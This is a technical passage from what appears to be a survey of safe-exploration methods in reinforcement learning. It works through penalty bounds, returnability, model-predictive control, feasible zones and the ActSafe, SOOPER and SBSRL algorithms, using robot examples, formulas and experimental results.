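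Suppose the workbench robot is moving at 10 centimetres per step, and each step of braking can cut that speed by up to 2. It needs 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20 centimetres to stop. If it is 15 centimetres from the edge, it is already in an irrecoverable state. Even at full braking, it has 7 centimetres left after one step and 1 centimetre after two, and a planner that checks only two steps ahead misses the fall because it happens on the third.

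Thomas and colleagues assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, H, whatever the agent does. If this robot's top speed is 10 centimetres per step, H is 4. With a perfect model, a planner that looks H steps ahead can identify and avoid every irrecoverable state. The assumption helps less with slow failures. A robot that has driven too far from its charger may run for hundreds of steps before its battery dies, and predictions that far ahead are seldom reliable.

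### How large the penalty has to be

Thomas and colleagues use H to calculate a penalty. After a violation, the agent receives a reward of −C at every step, forever. Let r_min and r_max be the smallest and largest rewards available before that. An action that leads into an irrecoverable state can earn at most r_max for H steps, followed by −C forever, while a safe action can always be followed by at least r_min forever. The unsafe action is therefore worth less if

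[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ)

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

If C meets this condition, the dynamics are deterministic, and the agent knows them, the optimal policy never takes an unsafe action. The formula supplies the penalty's scale, which addresses the usual objection that the designer may choose the wrong one. The required penalty grows exponentially with H because discounting reduces the weight of later penalties.

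Giving the agent an information bonus of between 0 and b at each step raises the minimum penalty required. The bonus changes as the agent learns, but the proof still holds with r_max + b in place of r_max because it uses only the largest and smallest possible rewards. The minimum rises by b(1/γᴴ − 1) if the bonus stops at the violation, or by b/γᴴ if the agent can go on collecting it afterwards, as the robot did on the gravel. The table gives the minimum C for a task reward between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of up to 1.63, the information in nats that the robot gained from its first trial at 9 volts.

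| Steps to the violation (H) | No bonus | Bonus stops at the violation | Bonus continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 3.01 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 4.91 | 6.54 |
| 20 | 7.23 | 19.0 | 20.6 |

A designer who considered only the task reward might set C to 0.6 for the robot with H = 4. With the bonus added, taking four steps at the highest reward and bonus and then falling would be worth 5.1, even if the bonus stopped at the fall. Staying in a safe place with nothing to earn or learn would be worth 0, so the agent could choose to fall.

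The designer therefore needs an upper limit on the bonus. The information gain at x is at most ½ ln(1 + k(x, x)/σₙ²) for a Gaussian process and at most ln 5 for an ensemble of five networks. If the bonus is the variance of the networks' predictions, it has no such limit. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm estimates r_min and r_max from the rewards the agent has received so far. That would be risky with an information bonus, because the largest bonuses are likely to be in places the agent has not visited.

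### Planning around accidents with a learned model

When the agent has to learn the dynamics, Thomas and colleagues use a model that predicts a set of possible next states for each action. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. The agent values each action by the worst state in its set, assuming it acts as well as possible from there. This pessimistic value is never higher than the true one. They prove that if at least one action has a pessimistic value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. Far from the data, the sets may be so large that no action reaches this threshold, and then the theorem does not guarantee safety.

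The practical algorithm, SMBPO, trains a policy on simulated 10-step trajectories that start from states the agent has already visited. It averages over the predictions of an ensemble of networks, because using the worst prediction made the agent too cautious and hindered exploration. The theorem therefore does not cover SMBPO.

The researchers tested SMBPO on four simulated robots. A hopper, an ant and a humanoid had to avoid falling over, and a half-cheetah had to keep its head off the ground. SMBPO performed as well as or better than four model-free safe-learning methods, with a fraction of their violations. The same algorithm without the penalty learned about as quickly but had more violations. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed learning. The experiments support using a short horizon and a large penalty. However, none of these agents received an information bonus, so the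 experiments do not test whether the penalty would still keep an agent safe when it has a strong incentive to explore.

### Being able to return

An agent that never violates a constraint can still get stuck. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require *returnability*. They imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random moment during its exploration. A policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that would then bring the agent home with a probability of at least δ:

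E[probability of reaching home from the state at recall] ≥ δ

The expectation covers the recall time, the randomness of the environment and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works.

Simpler definitions can fail. The agent has to know where the way back is, not just that one exists. Suppose the robot is on a ledge with a ramp on one side and a drop on the other, and it cannot tell which is which. A way back exists, but the robot has only an even chance of taking it. The agent also cannot safely plan with the average of the models it considers possible. Suppose a ramp is equally likely to be climbable or too steep. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability one half, so a robot that keeps trying always gets up in the end. In reality, either every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so the robot's chance of getting home is one half. A list of safe states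 and actions is not always enough either, because the risk of a slightly risky action may be acceptable once but not if the agent keeps repeating it.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. They instead use a stricter condition that is easier to check. To apply it, they plan with the average model and subtract a penalty at each step for uncertainty about where that step leads. Every policy that meets the condition is δ-safe, but the condition also excludes some δ-safe policies. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* later obtained similar guarantees with less computation.

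They tried the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2-kilometre by 1-kilometre patch of real Martian terrain. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees. A rover with no safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater. Over 15,000 steps, the rover with δ = 0.98 reduced the entropy of its height map 2.4 times as much as the unconstrained rover did, and the rover with δ = 0.70 reduced it 11 times as much. A rover that applied the constraint to the average model did as badly as the unconstrained one, even at δ = 0.98.

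Safety increased the information gained here because a stranded rover can learn little more, like the workbench robot in the pit. The result for δ = 0.70 is a weak argument for accepting a 30 per cent risk. It comes from one simulated expedition, and the algorithm treats the rover's current position as its new home every time it replans. The limit therefore applies to each plan separately, and the chance of getting stranded can build up over the expedition.

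### A plan that ends in the safe set

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea of a way back to machines with continuous motion. The designer has to provide a safe set of states and a backup controller that keeps the machine inside it. For a car, the safe set might be slow driving near the middle of the lane. The designer also provides a rough physical model, and a Gaussian process learns how the real machine differs from it.

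Before it acts, the agent works out where a sequence of actions could take the machine. It starts from the current state and encloses all the possible next states in an ellipsoid, R₁. It then takes every state in R₁ as a possible starting point for the second action, encloses the results in R₂, and continues in this way to R_T. At each step, it moves the ellipsoid according to a linear approximation of the physical model and then enlarges it to allow for an error of up to

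βσ(z) + ½ L₁l² + L₂l

in each state variable. Here z is the centre of the current ellipsoid together with the action, and l is the distance from the centre to the ellipsoid's furthest point. The first term is the Gaussian process's uncertainty at the centre. The second allows for curvature in the physical model, where L₁ limits how fast its slope can change. The third allows for the unknown part of the dynamics to differ between the centre and the edge, where L₂ limits how fast that part can change. Because l appears in two of the terms, a large ellipsoid makes the next one larger still.

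To slow this growth, each planned action includes a correction that steers the machine back towards the centre of the ellipsoid. In the earlier example, corrections that cut the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.8 would keep the robot's position error below 5 millimetres, instead of letting it reach 72 millimetres after fifteen steps.

The agent accepts a plan only if all the ellipsoids along the way satisfy the safety constraints and R_T lies entirely inside the safe set. It takes the first action, updates its model and searches for a new plan. If it finds none that it can accept, it carries out the rest of the last plan it accepted and then switches to the backup controller. Koller and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated, the machine stays safe for its whole operating time with probability at least 1 − δ.

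To explore, the agent chooses the most uncertain point from which it still has a way back:

next test = the (x, u) with the largest total σ(x, u), such that u begins an acceptable plan

This rule scores only the next measurement, as did the robot that drove into the pit. But the rule would not choose the jump, because no plan leads back from the pit to the bench. Immediate information gain can therefore work as an objective when a separate safety check covers enough future steps.

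### Testing horizons from one step to five

Koller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that started upright. Its motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. They varied T, the number of steps in the plan back to the safe set, from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, they could place the pendulum in any state before each measurement, as long as an acceptable plan started there.

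With T = 1, the agent could go only one step outside the safe set, and its information gain soon levelled off. Agents with shorter horizons generally learned more at first, but those with longer horizons overtook them after collecting some data. The best horizon was T = 4. At T = 5, the agent was too cautious at first because its model was so uncertain that the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside the safe set. This uncertainty shrank as the agent learned. Koller and colleagues suggest starting with a short horizon and lengthening it when the agent stops gaining information.

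In the second experiment, the agent made 200 measurements, each starting where the last had ended. A horizon of 4 was again the best, with 5 slightly behind. The researchers also tried an agent that planned two trajectories with the same first action, one leading back to the safe set and the other running five steps towards uncertain states. This agent gained more information than the standard one at every safety horizon except T = 1. Planning for information over many steps had already helped agents without a safety rule, and here it also helped an agent that had to keep a way back.

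*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), the extended version of the paper, explains why the two trajectories may need different lengths. A racing driver can plan an emergency stop over a short distance, but has to look much further ahead to judge how steering before a bend will affect the car's speed after it.

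It also explains why the agent should plan both trajectories together. A common alternative is a safety filter, which lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe action with the closest safe one. Koller and colleagues give the example of an agent that can move left, move right or stay still. The larger reward is one step to the left, but moving there is forbidden. A smaller reward is one step to the right. The agent keeps choosing left and the filter keeps making it stay still, so it never collects the reward on the right.

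An agent that seeks information may be especially prone to this. The places it avoids keep looking informative, so it has more and more reason to choose the action that the filter blocks.

The pendulum experiments made the safety problem easier than it would be on a real machine. The researchers took the safe set from the region where the backup controller actually stabilises the pendulum, which can't be found without the true dynamics. They also set β to 2, because the value the proof requires can be very conservative. They acknowledge that a suitable safe set and backup controller are hard to find for machines in general. The 2019 version relaxes one requirement by letting the backup controller leave the safe set for a while, as long as it never violates a constraint.

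### Two steps or three

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, compared two safety horizons in a version of the video game Pac-Man. The player has to collect two pieces of food without being caught by a ghost, which moves towards the player 90 per cent of the time. The agent counts the transitions it has seen and uses them to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state within m steps. For an action a in a state s that is not itself unsafe, the estimate is

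risk over m steps(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × lowest risk over m − 1 steps from s′

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk of an unsafe state is 1. The agent adds a margin for its own uncertainty about the transitions and rules out actions whose total exceeds a limit, in this case 0.33. If no action passes, it takes one with the lowest estimated risk.

The researchers ran one agent with m = 2 and one with m = 3 until each had succeeded in more than 75 per cent of its episodes.

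| Risk horizon | Successes | Failures | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 234 | 77 | 311 |
| 3 steps | 207 | 68 | 275 |

An agent that had no risk estimate and was only penalised for getting caught failed in all 1,500 episodes. Mitta and colleagues think the third step probably helped because it let the agent move away from danger earlier, before it reached a state with no escape. But they also offer a simpler explanation. The chance of an accident within three steps is at least as high as within two, so a longer horizon raises the risk estimates and rules out more actions. Lowering the limit and keeping the horizon at two steps might have worked just as well.

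The comparison is weak evidence. With one agent per horizon, a difference of nine failures could easily be chance. Both agents also failed in about 25 per cent of their episodes, because the researchers stopped each one as soon as its success rate passed 75 per cent. The agent with the longer horizon reached that point sooner, but it was no safer per episode over the whole run.

In another of their experiments, a risk limit of 1 per cent stopped the agent from exploring. The agent had to cross a slippery bridge with no prior knowledge of how its actions worked. When it first came near a hazard, every action looked too risky, so it picked one at random and happened to stay where it was. Nothing bad happened, so staying now looked like the safest action, and it stayed on every later visit. Mitta and colleagues conclude that an agent with any guarantee of safety may be unable to explore every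 state.

### Where safe exploration has to stop

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, work out how far such an agent can explore. Their *uncertain model* gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. A *feasible zone* is a set of state–action pairs in which every state satisfies the safety constraint and every possible next state under the model has at least one action in the zone. An agent that starts inside the zone can therefore stay safe forever.

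The zone and the model depend on each other. A more accurate model has fewer possible next states, so more pairs qualify for the zone, and a larger zone gives the agent more places to collect data. Yang and colleagues' method, safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Measure every pair in that zone, then remove from the model every next state that is inconsistent with the measurements.

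There is a proof that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes more uncertain. With finitely many states and actions, the process ends after a finite number of rounds at the equilibrium, where neither step changes anything.

The second step can enlarge the zone only if the agent can use measurements inside it to learn about state-action pairs outside it. Yang and colleagues prove that this is necessary, which is why safe exploration needs a continuity assumption. Like SafeOpt, they use a Lipschitz constant L to limit how much the next state can change when the state and action change slightly.

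The workbench robot can reach an equilibrium even in the simple case where an engineer carries it back after every trial. Suppose it can change its voltage only in steps of half a volt, and the designer knows that its stopping distance from the edge changes by at most 5 centimetres per volt. At 6 volts it stops 4 centimetres from the edge, so 6.5 volts must be safe. There it stops at 2.75 centimetres, which makes 7 volts safe, and at 7 volts it stops at 1.5 centimetres. At 7.5 volts it could stop anywhere from 4 centimetres inside the edge to 1 centimetre beyond it, so it must not try that voltage. If the distance keeps falling by 2.5 centimetres per volt, 7.5 volts is in fact safe, with 0.25 centimetres to spare. The robot can't find this out, because it has already measured every permitted voltage exactly and would learn nothing more by repeating those trials. It could go on only if the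 designer had a better assumption, for example that the distance changes by less than 3 centimetres per volt.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems with small grids of states, and it violated no constraints. On a double integrator, where the agent controls the acceleration of a moving point, it found all of the true feasible zone in 8 rounds. On a vehicle steering around an obstacle, it found 96 per cent in 10 rounds. On a pendulum, it stopped after 14 rounds, having found only 52 per cent. The equilibrium may have been that small. Or the method may have stopped short of it, because removing every inconsistent next state is NP-hard and the researchers used a faster approximation.

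The results depended heavily on the designer's initial assumptions. On the double integrator, the true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. With L set to 1.9, the method still found the whole zone, but with L set to 2.0 it found about 1 per cent. On the pendulum, making the initial model moderately more uncertain cut the share of the zone it found from 52 to 10 per cent. The absence of violations is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the researchers built each initial model around the true dynamics, which ensured that it was calibrated.

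An agent can be in a feasible zone and yet be unable to reach the rest of it. For example, a robot wedged in a groove could stay safe forever but never get out. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can start each run in any state it chooses. An agent that cannot be restarted would also need to be able to return from the states it visits, and might have to stop exploring sooner.

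At the equilibrium, some uncertainty remains outside the zone. On the double integrator, the final model was exact inside the true feasible zone, but outside it still allowed an average of 5.6 wrong next states for each pair. The agent could have ruled these out only by taking actions that would have led to a violation. On the pendulum, nearly half of the safe pairs also remained outside the zone, and the agent had no safe way to tell them from the dangerous ones.

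## ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL: optimistic about information, pessimistic about cost

Yang and colleagues' method has to measure every state–action pair in its feasible zone, so it suits small grids better than robots with continuous motion. ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL instead certify a whole policy as safe if its expected cost over an episode stays within a budget, even under the worst model that still fits the data. Overlapping groups of researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, developed the three methods between 2024 and 2026. All three gather information along entire trajectories and limit cost separately, but they balance learning against the task differently.

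### The models that still fit the data

In each episode, the agent chooses a policy, follows it for a number of steps, and adds the data to its model. The next episode starts from a fresh initial state. A function is a *plausible model* if it stays within βσ(x) of the model's mean prediction μ(x) at every state-action pair x. If the agent's model is calibrated, the true dynamics are among the plausible models with probability at least 1 − δ.

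Let J(π, f) be the expected total cost of policy π if the dynamics are f. Then

worst-case cost of π = the largest J(π, f) over all plausible models f

is at least as high as the true expected cost. A policy whose worst-case cost is within the budget is therefore also within the budget on the real system.

Suppose the workbench robot can drive slowly, moderately or fast. A fall has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.05 falls per episode. The robot's data so far fit three models, which differ in tyre grip. The last column gives the most information the robot could gain under any of the three.

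| Policy | Cost, good grip | Cost, medium grip | Cost, poor grip | Most information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| Fast | 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3.5 |

An agent that seeks only information drives fast. So does an agent that checks the cost only under its best guess, medium grip, where it expects 0.02 falls per episode. A pessimistic agent drives at moderate speed because driving fast could cause 0.30 falls per episode if the grip is poor. If the new data rule out poor grip, the worst-case cost of driving fast drops to 0.02, and the agent may try it next. If the grip is poor, the agent continues to avoid driving fast.

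The model that predicts the most information can differ from the one that predicts the highest cost. Driving at moderate speed might be most informative if the tyres grip well and carry the robot further, but most dangerous if they grip poorly. The agent can use both predictions without reconciling them. Overestimating the information wastes an episode, but underestimating the cost may break the robot.

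### OPAX, which is only optimistic

Sukhija and colleagues' OPAX has no safety rule. In each episode it looks for the policy with the largest

E[Σ ln(1 + σ²(xₜ)/σₙ²)]

where the sum runs over the whole trajectory and over every variable in the state. To plan that trajectory, the agent needs to know where its actions lead, which is what it is trying to learn. Planning with the mean prediction alone is vulnerable to errors in the model, so OPAX lets the planner pick the outcome it prefers within the plausible range:

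next state = μ(x) + βσ(x)η + noise

The planner chooses η, between −1 and 1, as if it were an extra control. Suppose the model predicts that the workbench robot will move 10 centimetres per step, give or take 2. After five steps, the mean prediction is 50 centimetres, but by varying η the planner can predict any position from 40 to 60. If there is an unexplored patch at 58 centimetres, an optimistic planner will try to reach it.

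OPAX plans ahead within an episode but chooses policies greedily from one episode to the next. Sukhija and colleagues note that planning a sequence of policies is hard even when the agent knows the dynamics. Resetting the agent after each episode makes this greedy choice less harmful, as a fresh start does in safe Bayesian optimisation.

For Gaussian process models, they prove that the epistemic uncertainty converges to zero and bound how much data this takes. The guarantee covers every state and action that some policy can reach within an episode, including the harmful ones. The agent therefore has to visit a hazard unless the model can learn about it from data collected elsewhere.

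### ActSafe: the most uncertain policy that is certified safe

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, added a safety rule to this kind of exploration. Their paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. ActSafe first explores for a set number of episodes, using

next policy = the certified π with the largest E[Σ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖]

where ‖σ‖ combines the model's uncertainty about all the state variables into one number. Like OPAX, it imagines the most informative plausible dynamics. After this stage, it stops seeking information and maximises the task reward among the certified policies.

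Exploring inside the safe set can enlarge it because the worst-case cost of a certified policy is usually higher than its true cost. Suppose the budget is 0.05, and driving at moderate speed has a true cost of 0.01 but a worst-case cost of 0.04 under the current model. That leaves only 0.01 to cover the extra risk of a slightly different policy. Once the robot has driven that way often enough to bring the worst case close to 0.01, nearly 0.04 is left, and the agent can certify policies that differ more.

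The proof makes this precise with a rule like SafeOpt's, but with policies in place of settings. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

worst-case cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where d is the budget and D limits how much more π could cost than π′. If T is the number of steps in an episode and Δₜ is the difference between the two policies' actions at step t, then

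D(π, π′) = E[Σ ( min(L_c Δₜ, 2C) + T·C·min(L_f Δₜ/σₙ, 1) )]

Here C is the highest possible cost per step, and L_c and L_f bound how fast the cost and the dynamics can change. The first term accounts for the direct effect of a different action on the cost, and the second accounts for its effect on later states and their possible costs.

This limit can be very conservative. In a ten-step episode where C, L_c and L_f all equal 1 and the noise standard deviation is 0.1, D is 1,010Δ for two policies that differ by a small amount, Δ volts, at every step. With 0.04 of the budget to spare, the agent can certify only policies within about 0.00004 volts of the old one. If it always had that much to spare, it would need about 25,000 expansions to change its voltage by one volt.

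ActSafe's practical version avoids this by checking the worst-case cost of each candidate policy directly, as in the table of driving speeds. A policy that passes is safe if the true dynamics are among the plausible models, even if it differs greatly from earlier policies.

### What the theorem promises

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that the idealised ActSafe runs has a true expected cost within the budget. After enough episodes, it also finds a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best it could reach by expanding its initial safe set H times. The bound on the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to H + 1 and 1/ε², and it includes a factor of the episode length to the sixth power.

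The theorem assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe policy, which As and colleagues call crucial because no method can ensure safety without prior knowledge of the system. The theorem also requires Gaussian noise, continuous policies, limits on how fast the dynamics and costs can change, and a bound B on the norm of the dynamics, the same kind of bound that Fiedler and colleagues found hard to justify for SafeOpt.

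Even with all these assumptions, an individual episode can exceed the budget, because the limit applies to the expected cost. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) certifies states instead of policies, using SafeOpt's rule for certifying settings. The agent moves only between certified states, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every state it ever visits is safe, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the expected cost.

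### Testing pessimism on ActSafe

As and colleagues ran ActSafe with a Gaussian process on a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart. The pendulum incurred a cost when it rotated faster than 6 radians per second, and the cart when it moved more than 0.5 units from the centre. They compared ActSafe with OPAX and with a version of ActSafe that checked the cost only under the mean prediction. After ten episodes of exploration, each agent used its learned model to swing the pole upright.

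ActSafe incurred no safety cost while learning, whereas the other two methods violated the constraint. On the pendulum, ActSafe and OPAX both covered the state space well, but only ActSafe stayed within the speed limit. ActSafe's final reward was lower than the other two methods'. The version without pessimism differed from ActSafe only in how it judged safety, so this comparison is good evidence that checking only the model's best guess is not enough to ensure safety.

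The experiments are weaker evidence for the theorem. The pendulum had a budget of zero, so under the proof's expansion rule, no policy that acted differently from the initial ones could have joined the safe set. The researchers relied instead on an approximation of the practical test. They simulated several trajectories for each plan, drew each next state at random from the model's prediction, and used the highest total cost. As in SAMBA, the errors in such a trajectory partly cancel, so even the highest total can be below the true worst-case cost.

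### Learning from images

For harder tasks, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks that predict future camera images in a compressed form. They approximated the worst-case cost by adding a penalty to the cost of each step:

c(s, a) + λ‖σ(s, a)‖

where σ is the disagreement between the networks and λ is a setting that the researchers choose. A network with random initial weights has no useful estimate of its own uncertainty. They therefore gave every method a warm-up period of 200,000 steps in which safety violations did not count.

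In tasks from Safety Gym, a simulated robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. Across ten random seeds, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the three other methods after the warm-up, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method. The warm-up was only 4 per cent of the 5 million training steps, but that was still 200 full unrestricted episodes, which many physical robots would not survive without supervision. As and colleagues suggest that an engineer could supervise this data collection.

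A simulator can sometimes replace the warm-up. In another experiment, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulation and then moved to a second with different motor gears and floor damping. The agent did not always make this transfer safely without pessimism and a solver designed to keep every update within the constraint.

To test whether seeking information helped with the task, the researchers rewarded the robot only when it was close to success. ActSafe did much better than an agent that maximised this sparse reward directly, and exceeded the safety budget only once.

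On a cart-pole task with a sparse reward, ActSafe also learned faster than OPAX. It had explored enough to solve the task after 1 million steps, while OPAX could not solve it at that point but could after 1.25 million. ActSafe was faster because its safety rule kept it in a smaller region that contained the reward. If the best states had been outside the region it could certify as safe, the same rule would have kept it from finding them.

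### SOOPER: handing over in time

ActSafe's theorem covers the reward only after the exploration stage, so the agent may perform very badly at the task until then. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method designed to let an agent explore and work on the task at the same time. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy, called a *policy prior*, trained in a simulator or on recorded data.

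The agent explores with a second policy, which it keeps improving. Before each action, it adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes the action and then lets the prior take over:

cost so far + γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ)

If the total is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise the prior takes over for the rest of the episode.

Q is the expected discounted sum of c(s, a) + λ‖σ(s, a)‖ along a trajectory that the mean model predicts. Wendl and colleagues prove that with a large enough λ, Q is at least as high as the cost under any plausible model, so the agent does not have to search for the one with the highest cost.

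Suppose the workbench robot is charged for each step it spends near the edge. The budget is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Step | Cost so far | Q | Q, discounted | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Explore |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.64 | Explore |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.93 | Explore |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.10 | Hand over |

At step 3, the next exploratory action could take the total over the budget, so the prior takes over and drives the robot away from the edge. The budget still covers this because the check at step 2 included it. If the estimate is sound, the expected total at handover is at most 0.93. Koller and colleagues' agent also made sure before every action that it could return to safety, but this required a plan that ended in a known safe set of states, whereas SOOPER needs only enough budget for the prior.

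As the robot learns, it can explore for longer. Suppose that at step 3, Q is a predicted cost of 0.50 plus an uncertainty penalty of 0.40. If later episodes reduce the penalty to 0.10, the total falls to 0.88, and the robot may take the action that the rule blocked before. SOOPER thus expands its set of safe policies without listing them.

Like ActSafe's constraint, the handover rule limits only the expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the budget.

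The λ in the proof can be enormous. It is proportional to

γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σₙ

where n is the number of state variables. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and costs and kernel values of at most 1, λ is 5,940. A model uncertainty of 0.001, a hundredth of the noise, would then add about 6 to the cost of each step, although the true cost per step could never exceed 1. On a simulated cart-pole, Wendl and colleagues found that a higher λ kept the cost within budget more reliably, while a lower one gave a higher reward.

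### Simulated episodes that end at the handover

The exploring policy trains inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the handover rule would apply, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. If the estimate is 3 and a lower-cost route would earn 5, the agent learns to take that route. If the estimate is 6, the agent has no reason to avoid the handover.

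Ending the simulated episodes at the handover turns a safety-constrained problem into an unconstrained one. It also addresses the problem Koller and colleagues described with safety filters, in which an agent keeps choosing an action that the filter blocks. When Wendl and colleagues let the episodes continue past the handover, the agents kept incurring high costs on the cart-pole and a simulated race car. When the episodes ended at the handover, the agents used the prior less and less as training went on.

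To encourage exploration, SOOPER adds an information bonus to the reward in these simulated episodes:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ(r + λ′‖σ‖)]

Here r includes the final reward at the handover, and λ′ combines the weights for exploring the task and expanding the safe set. The same uncertainty that attracts the agent to an unfamiliar place also makes the handover rule stricter there. The agent collects the bonus only until the handover, so it does best in places uncertain enough to be informative but not so uncertain that the prior takes over.

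Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on *cumulative regret*, which is the total reward that the agent loses over N episodes by not using the best safe policy from the start:

regret ≤ constant × Γ^(7/2) × √N

Γ is the most information the agent could gain from about N log N observations. If Γ stayed constant, quadrupling the number of episodes would at most double the bound on the total loss and would halve the bound on the average loss per episode. But Γ grows with N, and it must grow more slowly than the seventh root of N for the bound to guarantee that the average loss approaches zero. The common squared exponential kernel meets this condition, but kernels for rougher functions may not.

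The best bonus weight λ′ has to be found by experiment. On the cart-pole, the agent left the safe region unexplored when λ′ was small, and explored so much that its reward suffered when λ′ was large. Cumulative regret was lowest at intermediate values.

### From the simulator to a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a cart-pole. They trained each prior with altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, to imitate the gap between a simulator and reality. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five tasks. On each task, its final reward matched or beat that of every other method that met the constraint. These results are averages over five seeds, and they estimated each policy's cost from 128 trajectories.

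Another experiment compared the prior with a simpler backup that only brakes. Both kept a simulated robot within its budget, but the agent with the braking backup was slower to learn to reach a small goal. The prior had already learned to reach a larger goal, so it could continue the task after the handover. Agents that trained their exploring policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes with either backup.

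The most realistic test used a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller chose a new action 60 times a second, with delays in the motors and the position measurements. The prior came from a simulator, and SOOPER continued learning on the real car. Over five seeds, its reward rose to about twice the prior's, and its cost stayed within the budget throughout. The cost of touching a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a light touch used much less of the budget than a crash.

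### SBSRL: a limit on every sampled model

SOOPER's penalty can be far too cautious, and its bonus needs tuning. In May 2026, Vignola, Lee and colleagues proposed alternatives to both in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SBSRL, draws M random functions from a Gaussian process before learning starts and treats each as a possible version of the dynamics. A policy must keep its expected cost within a slightly reduced budget on every one of them:

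J(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, …, M

With enough samples, at least one is probably within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The reduction Δ allows for the remaining gap:

Δ = ζ√n T²C/σₙ

After each episode, SBSRL clips the samples to the range supported by the latest data, so the constraint gradually becomes less strict. Unlike the random trajectories in ActSafe's experiments, each sample is a single consistent function. If it overestimates the tyres' grip at a certain speed and position, it does so every time the robot returns there, so the errors do not simply cancel over more steps.

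The number of samples that the proof requires is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

where exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that one random function with a mean of zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere. If this probability is 0.1 and B is 1, a system with two state variables needs 813 samples for δ = 0.05, and one with four needs about 221,000. The experiments used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five neural networks on the robot. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

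### A minimum amount of information

SBSRL has no information bonus. It maximises the task reward and requires the total uncertainty along the planned trajectory to reach a threshold:

E[Σ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖] ≥ threshold

If the highest-reward policy is informative enough, the agent uses it. If no safe policy reaches the information threshold, the agent stops exploring, because its model is already accurate enough along every trajectory it may take.

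Suppose the workbench robot has three certified policies.

| Policy | Task reward | Total uncertainty | Score, λ′ = 1 | Score, λ′ = 2 | Score, λ′ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Small detour | 9 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Long detour | 4 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 |

ActSafe ignores the reward in its exploration stage, so it takes the long detour. An agent with a bonus like SOOPER's takes the direct route, the small detour or the long one, depending on λ′. With a threshold of 1, SBSRL takes the small detour, which has the higher reward of the two policies that are informative enough. If the uncertainty of every route later fell below 1, SBSRL would return to the direct route.

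The threshold also needs tuning. Vignola and colleagues found the value given by the theorem difficult to estimate, so they chose one by experiment. When they set the threshold too high, no safe policy could reach it, so the agent stopped exploring early and behaved as if it had no threshold. This is milder than the effect of an oversized bonus, which can lead the agent to neglect its task.

The SBSRL paper proves that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy SBSRL runs has an expected cost within the budget. SBSRL stops exploring after a finite number of episodes, with a policy whose reward is within ε of the best in a region around its starting policies. This region contains only policies that connect to a starting policy through a continuous series of safe ones, with some of the budget to spare. An excellent safe policy may lie outside it, just as SafeOpt may never reach a better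 setting beyond an unsafe band.

### SBSRL on the pendulum and the race car

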